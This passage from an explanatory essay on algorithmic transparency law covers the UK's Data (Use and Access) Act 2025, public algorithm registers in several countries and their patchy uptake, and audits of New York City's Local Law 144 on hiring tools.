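The commentary lets lenders choose how to pick the principal reasons. They may compare the applicant with all applicants or with those who only just passed, and the choice can change which reasons they give. If the benefits office had to follow the same rule, it could compare our claimant with the average claimant, as we did earlier, and give late forms as the main reason for flagging her. It could also compare her with claimants who narrowly escaped a flag. Suppose they had on average five late forms, 26 months at their address and a household of three, which gives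 them 69 points. Her five late forms would then make no difference, and the only factor against her would be her shorter time at the address. Both explanations would be lawful, but only the first would give her a reason to look for postal receipts.

### Britain after 2025

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced its Article 22 with new rules, in force since February 2026. Organisations may now make significant decisions by automated means on most of the legal grounds for handling personal data. Previously, they needed one of Article 22's three exceptions. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data. A decision counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement", which makes it harder for an organisation to avoid the rules by having an official routinely approve the system's output.

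An organisation that makes an automated decision about a person must give them information about it and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These safeguards now apply generally, including to automated decisions by public bodies. British claimants now have clearer rights after an automated decision than they used to, but less protection against being subject to one.

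The Act does not specify how detailed the information must be. British courts may take account of the Dun & Bradstreet judgment but do not have to follow it, because it came after Britain left the EU. English law does not place a general duty on public bodies to give reasons, although judges often require them when fairness demands it, as do many statutes in particular fields. If the DWP's trial model flags a claim for review and a member of staff genuinely decides whether to review it, the new safeguards for automated decisions would probably not apply. The claimant could ask for the data the department holds about her, but might find that it is all correct.

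## Legal duties to publish, and how far they are met

A claimant has to suspect that a system scored her before she can ask an office for her data. Some governments therefore expect organisations to publish information about their systems without waiting for a request. If the benefits office had such a duty, the claimant could look up its system before the office wrote to her, and so could a journalist with no claim.

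### What organisations have to publish

Six well-known schemes ask for quite different things.

| Scheme | Purpose | Workings | Results | Reasons for adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU database of high-risk systems | Yes | Short description of data and logic | Expected accuracy, in the instructions for use | No |
| Dutch Algorithm Register | Yes | Description of data and method | Optional | Yes, briefly |
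| UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard | Yes | Description of data and model | Performance and fairness tests | Yes, with alternatives considered |
| Canadian impact assessment | Yes | In part | Under a separate duty | Yes |
| French duty to publish rules | Not expressly | The rules themselves | No | No |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | No | No | Selection rates by sex and race | No |

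The EU, French and New York duties are laws. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making is an instruction from the government to its own departments. A minister described the British standard, usually called the ATRS, as "a policy mandate rather than a legislative requirement" in an answer that appears in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026). The Dutch register opened in 2022 without any general legal duty to use it.

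The French law, which dates from 2016, requires the most disclosure about how algorithms work. All but the smallest public bodies must publish the rules of the main algorithms on which they base decisions about individuals. A French benefits office that used Rule A to decide claims would probably have to put the formula online. If it used Rule A only to choose whom to investigate, it could argue that flagging someone is not a decision. It could also argue that publishing the formula would help people commit fraud, since the law protects secrets that matter for detecting offences.

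In Canada, a federal department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before it starts using an algorithmic decision system, and publish the result. The assessment is a questionnaire on topics such as how long a decision's effects last and whether they are reversible. The score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines which of four levels the system falls under. The software may decide alone at Level II, but a person must make the final decision at Level III, which starts above 50 per cent.

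A second set of questions covers precautions, such as testing the data for bias. A department that earns at least 80 per cent of the points for precautions gets a 15 per cent reduction in its system's risk score. A system that scored 55 per cent would then drop to Level II and no longer need a human decision-maker, purely because of the department's own answers. Publication matters because it lets outsiders dispute those answers.

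Companies that make high-risk systems will have to enter them in the EU database. Public bodies that use the systems must register too, and summarise their assessment of the effects on people's rights, but private users such as banks do not have to. Someone who is refused a loan might therefore find a credit-scoring product in the database without learning whether her bank uses it. Entries about policing, migration and border control will go into a section closed to the public. The database is unlikely to contain much before the main duties for high-risk systems apply in December 2027.

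The British, Dutch and Canadian forms are closer to publicity than the French law, because they include a question about why an organisation adopted its system. But an office can answer that it wanted to process claims faster, without explaining why household size should count against anyone. None of the six schemes specifically calls for a justification of each input.

### One entry, field by field

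Amsterdam's entry for Smart Check in the Dutch register is fuller than many. A claimant and a journalist could still learn only so much from it:

- **Status.** The entry marks the system as out of use. A new applicant can stop worrying about it, but someone the city investigated in 2023 can't tell whether it scored her.
- **Purpose.** The city wanted fewer investigations, with good grounds for refusal in more of them. A journalist could turn this into two figures to ask for.
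- **Data.** The entry names kinds of facts, such as address and income, but not all 15 inputs. An applicant could check that the city had her address right. She could not rule out an input she would object to.
- **Workings.** The weights and the cut-off are missing. The city does claim that the algorithm shows which data led to a label, and an applicant could quote that claim when asking about her own case.
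- **Human role.** The entry sets out who handled a flagged application at each stage. This tells an applicant whom to question, but a description of a procedure cannot show how often staff rejected a flag.
- **Results.** The entry still describes the model as fairer than the old process, although the pilot found a new bias against women. A reader who relied on it would be misled.

A journalist can use the entry mainly to learn that a system existed and which office ran it, and then request the code and test results. The claimant could not tell from the entry whether the city had treated her fairly.

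### Counting the records

The British government published the ATRS in November 2021, but few organisations used it at first. In March 2024 the National Audit Office, which examines public spending for Parliament, reported that only eight of the 32 bodies that answered its survey always or usually complied with it. There were seven records at the time, according to Computer Weekly's *DSIT permanent secretary says more AI transparency needed*. By the end of January 2025 there were 33, ten of them from local authorities that had no obligation to publish.

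That March, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee complained that too few departments were reporting and asked for an update within six months (The Stack, *UK gov's AI ambitions at odds with creaking legacy kit*). The total reached 59 in May 2025 (Data in government, *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government*, 2025) and 125 by April 2026 (*Designing transparency for government AI*).

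Spending controls probably explain part of the increase. Ministers announced in February 2024 that the standard would become mandatory for departments, and the government now requires teams to commit to publishing a record before they receive funds for a tool the standard covers. This gives officials a strong reason to comply, though a weaker one if their department has already paid for the tool.

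The figure of 125 is hard to interpret without knowing how many tools there are. Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* reports that by the end of 2025 departments had published records for every tool they had identified by March 2025 as within the standard's scope. It calls the result "a full picture" of central government services. That picture excludes the separate public bodies that departments oversee, and any tools that departments missed or found later. In February 2026 the minister told Parliament that no single mandatory mechanism counted every AI tool in use. Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025) reports that suppliers can also rely on exemptions for commercially sensitive details.

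For *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 government organisations which AI systems they used. The organisations reported 433 systems, of which only 5 per cent were in the Algorithm Register. Some of the others were experiments or internal aids, for which an entry may matter less, but a gap that large suggests that a voluntary register is a poor guide to what a government uses.

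In October 2025 Australia's information commissioner checked what 23 federal agencies with legal power to automate decisions had published. IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems* reports that four disclosed using automation, nine mentioned it without confirming that they used it, and ten did not mention it. One agency promised in its AI statement that it did not use AI without human oversight, yet its online portal calculated fees automatically. The statement could still be true, because a fee calculator need not involve AI. The commissioner therefore asked agencies to list every kind of automated decision-making, including simple calculators.

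These figures show how little the public could find out, but they do not show that 19 agencies were hiding something, since an agency may have the power to automate decisions and never use it.

### Hiring tools in New York

The same ambiguity affects Local Law 144, which New York City has applied to employers since July 2023. An employer that uses certain automated tools to hire or promote people must have had the tool audited for bias within the past year. It must also publish a summary of the audit on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

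The main figure in a summary is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The women's ratio is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer that published a ratio of 0.4 would still comply.

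In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues tested compliance by having 155 students search for the audit reports and notices of 391 employers, much as a job seeker might. Only 18 employers had posted audit reports, and 13 had posted notices.

The study could not show how many employers were breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces a human decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs does. They don't have to publish that judgement. A company with no notice on its website may have no such tool, may have one that it considers merely advisory, or may be ignoring the law, and a job seeker can't tell which from the website. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

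Some employers have used this freedom. New York City's final rules of April 2023 made the duty depend on whether a tool's output outweighs the other factors in a decision. In ION Analytics' *NYC AI Audit Law*, an adviser says that several of his clients then put their audits aside because they thought their staff had enough influence over decisions for the duty not to apply.

Gerchick and colleagues looked for every audit published by early November 2024. They found 116, in 44 reports, covering about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, a list of America's largest companies. According to an industry report, over 98 per cent of those companies use software to track applicants. Comparing the two figures exaggerates the problem, because the law doesn't cover software that only stores applications.

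The search took hundreds of hours over more than a year because the city kept no public collection of audits. Some employers and auditors replaced an old report with a new one at the same web address. The researchers had to leave out one report because it disappeared before they had saved a proper copy.

Most of the published results look good. Wright and colleagues collected reports containing 386 impact ratios, of which 96 per cent were above 0.8. These results are weak evidence about hiring tools in general, because an employer with a bad result has a reason to decide that the law does not cover its tool.

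Even the good results may be unreliable, since many applicants do not state their sex or race. Suppose an audit lists 100 men, of whom 50 advanced, and 100 women, of whom 42 advanced, so the published ratio is 0.84. Another 40 applicants did not give their sex, and 20 of them advanced. If the 20 who advanced were all men and the 20 who were rejected were all women, the true rates would be 70 out of 120 for men and 42 out of 120 for women, and the ratio would fall to 0.6. That is the extreme case, but Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often hide a ratio below 0.8.

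The audits also may not measure what matters to applicants. For a tool that scores people, the employer reports how many in each group scored above the median. Men and women could be equally common in the top half of 200 applicants even if all ten people invited to interview were men.

### What the city's inspectors missed

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, called New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). According to the Comptroller's newsletter, reproduced by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the city's consumer and worker protection department struggled to find breaches when employers disclosed nothing.

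*NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, an IT company's blog post, gives more figures from the audit. City staff had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible breaches. The city had received only two complaints in two years. When the auditors made 12 test calls to complain about a hiring tool, operators sent only three to the right place. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that the city has agreed to adopt most of the audit's recommendations.

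The city's record of its own systems has a similar weakness. Under another law, Local Law 35, the city publishes an annual list of the algorithmic tools its agencies use. The March 2026 list was the longest yet, but a state audit that August criticised the city for relying on agencies to report their own tools (City & State, 2026). The list may have grown because reporting improved, because agencies used more tools, or both.

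### Whether publication changes anything

The clearest British example is the formula that England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used to set A-level grades in August 2020, when the pandemic prevented exams. About 39 per cent of the grades were lower than teachers had predicted. The formula relied more on teachers' predictions in small classes, which are more common in private schools, so it helped private school pupils. The government abandoned the formula four days after the results came out.

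Ofqual published a technical report of more than 300 pages on results day, and statisticians used it to explain why the grades were unfair. But the government probably gave way for other reasons. Students could compare their grades with their teachers' predictions, and the national figures showed that thousands of others had the same complaint. Unlike most people whom an office suspects of fraud, they also had the support of schools, parents and newspapers.

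In France, a group representing school students campaigned for the release of the code behind Admission Post-Bac, the system that allocated university places. The education ministry released it in 2016, which helped critics show how the system ranked applicants, including its use of a lottery for oversubscribed courses. In 2017 the data protection authority told the ministry to stop letting the algorithm decide alone, and Parcoursup replaced Admission Post-Bac in 2018. Besides the evidence from the code, a shortage of places in 2017 had made the lottery politically embarrassing.

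A routine register entry did not prompt the change in either case. Amsterdam also dropped Smart Check because of the results of its own pilot, not because of its register entry. In March 2026, the Government Digital Service evaluated how far ATRS records increase public understanding and trust, but an office can gain trust without improving its system.

An official who knows she must publicly describe a tool's fairness tests may order the tests or decide not to buy the tool. A study of published records would miss tools rejected for this reason. This possibility is a good reason not to dismiss registers, but showing that it happens often would require comparing purchases before and after the duty began.

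### Who has to read the records

One objection to disclosure duties is that they shift work from organisations to people who cannot do it. The office fills in a form, and the claimant has to find it, understand it, notice what is wrong and persuade someone to act. Smith (2025), in *If transparency is the solution, are we really addressing the problems*, warns that officials may treat such paperwork as proof that they have obeyed the law. She adds that many people do not know their rights, let alone when someone has infringed them. Pamuk similarly objects that counterfactual explanations make the outcome the individual's responsibility and leave the system's own terms unchallenged.

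The two complaints in New York support this objection. It is much more likely that most applicants never knew a tool had screened them than that only two in two years had grounds to complain. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, also found that people in Britain are often unaware of AI that affects their rights.

Defenders of disclosure can reply that the records are mainly for journalists, courts, researchers and auditors, who use them on claimants' behalf. Loi and Spielkamp argue that a public body can answer to citizens through auditors. Evidence from New York also supports this reply. State auditors found many more possible breaches than the city had found, and Gerchick and colleagues turned scattered documents into a dataset that anyone can use.

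The reply works only if someone with the skill to read the records also has the power to act on them. Gerchick and colleagues could criticise an employer but not fine it. The city could impose fines but found almost no violations. ION Analytics puts the fines at $500 for a first violation and $1,500 a day per tool after that.

Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central collection of reports, a standard format and a duty to preserve old reports, all of which would help readers. The law could also require employers to declare which tools they consider outside its scope, and why. Inspectors would then have a specific claim to check when an employer has posted no report.

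In Britain the argument is about whether the duty to publish should be law. Public Law Project's *ATRS joint letter* (2024) cites a House of Lords committee's finding that without a central record it was "virtually impossible" to discover where and how departments used AI. The charity's *Securing meaningful transparency of public sector AI* (2024) calls for a legally enforceable duty. Computer Weekly's *Lords debate government approach to automated decision-making* reports that when a member of the Lords introduced a bill on public-sector algorithms, the government replied that its planned data reforms and the ATRS already dealt with his concerns. Courts can sometimes hold a department to its own policy, but a statute would give a charity much firmer grounds to sue over a missing record.
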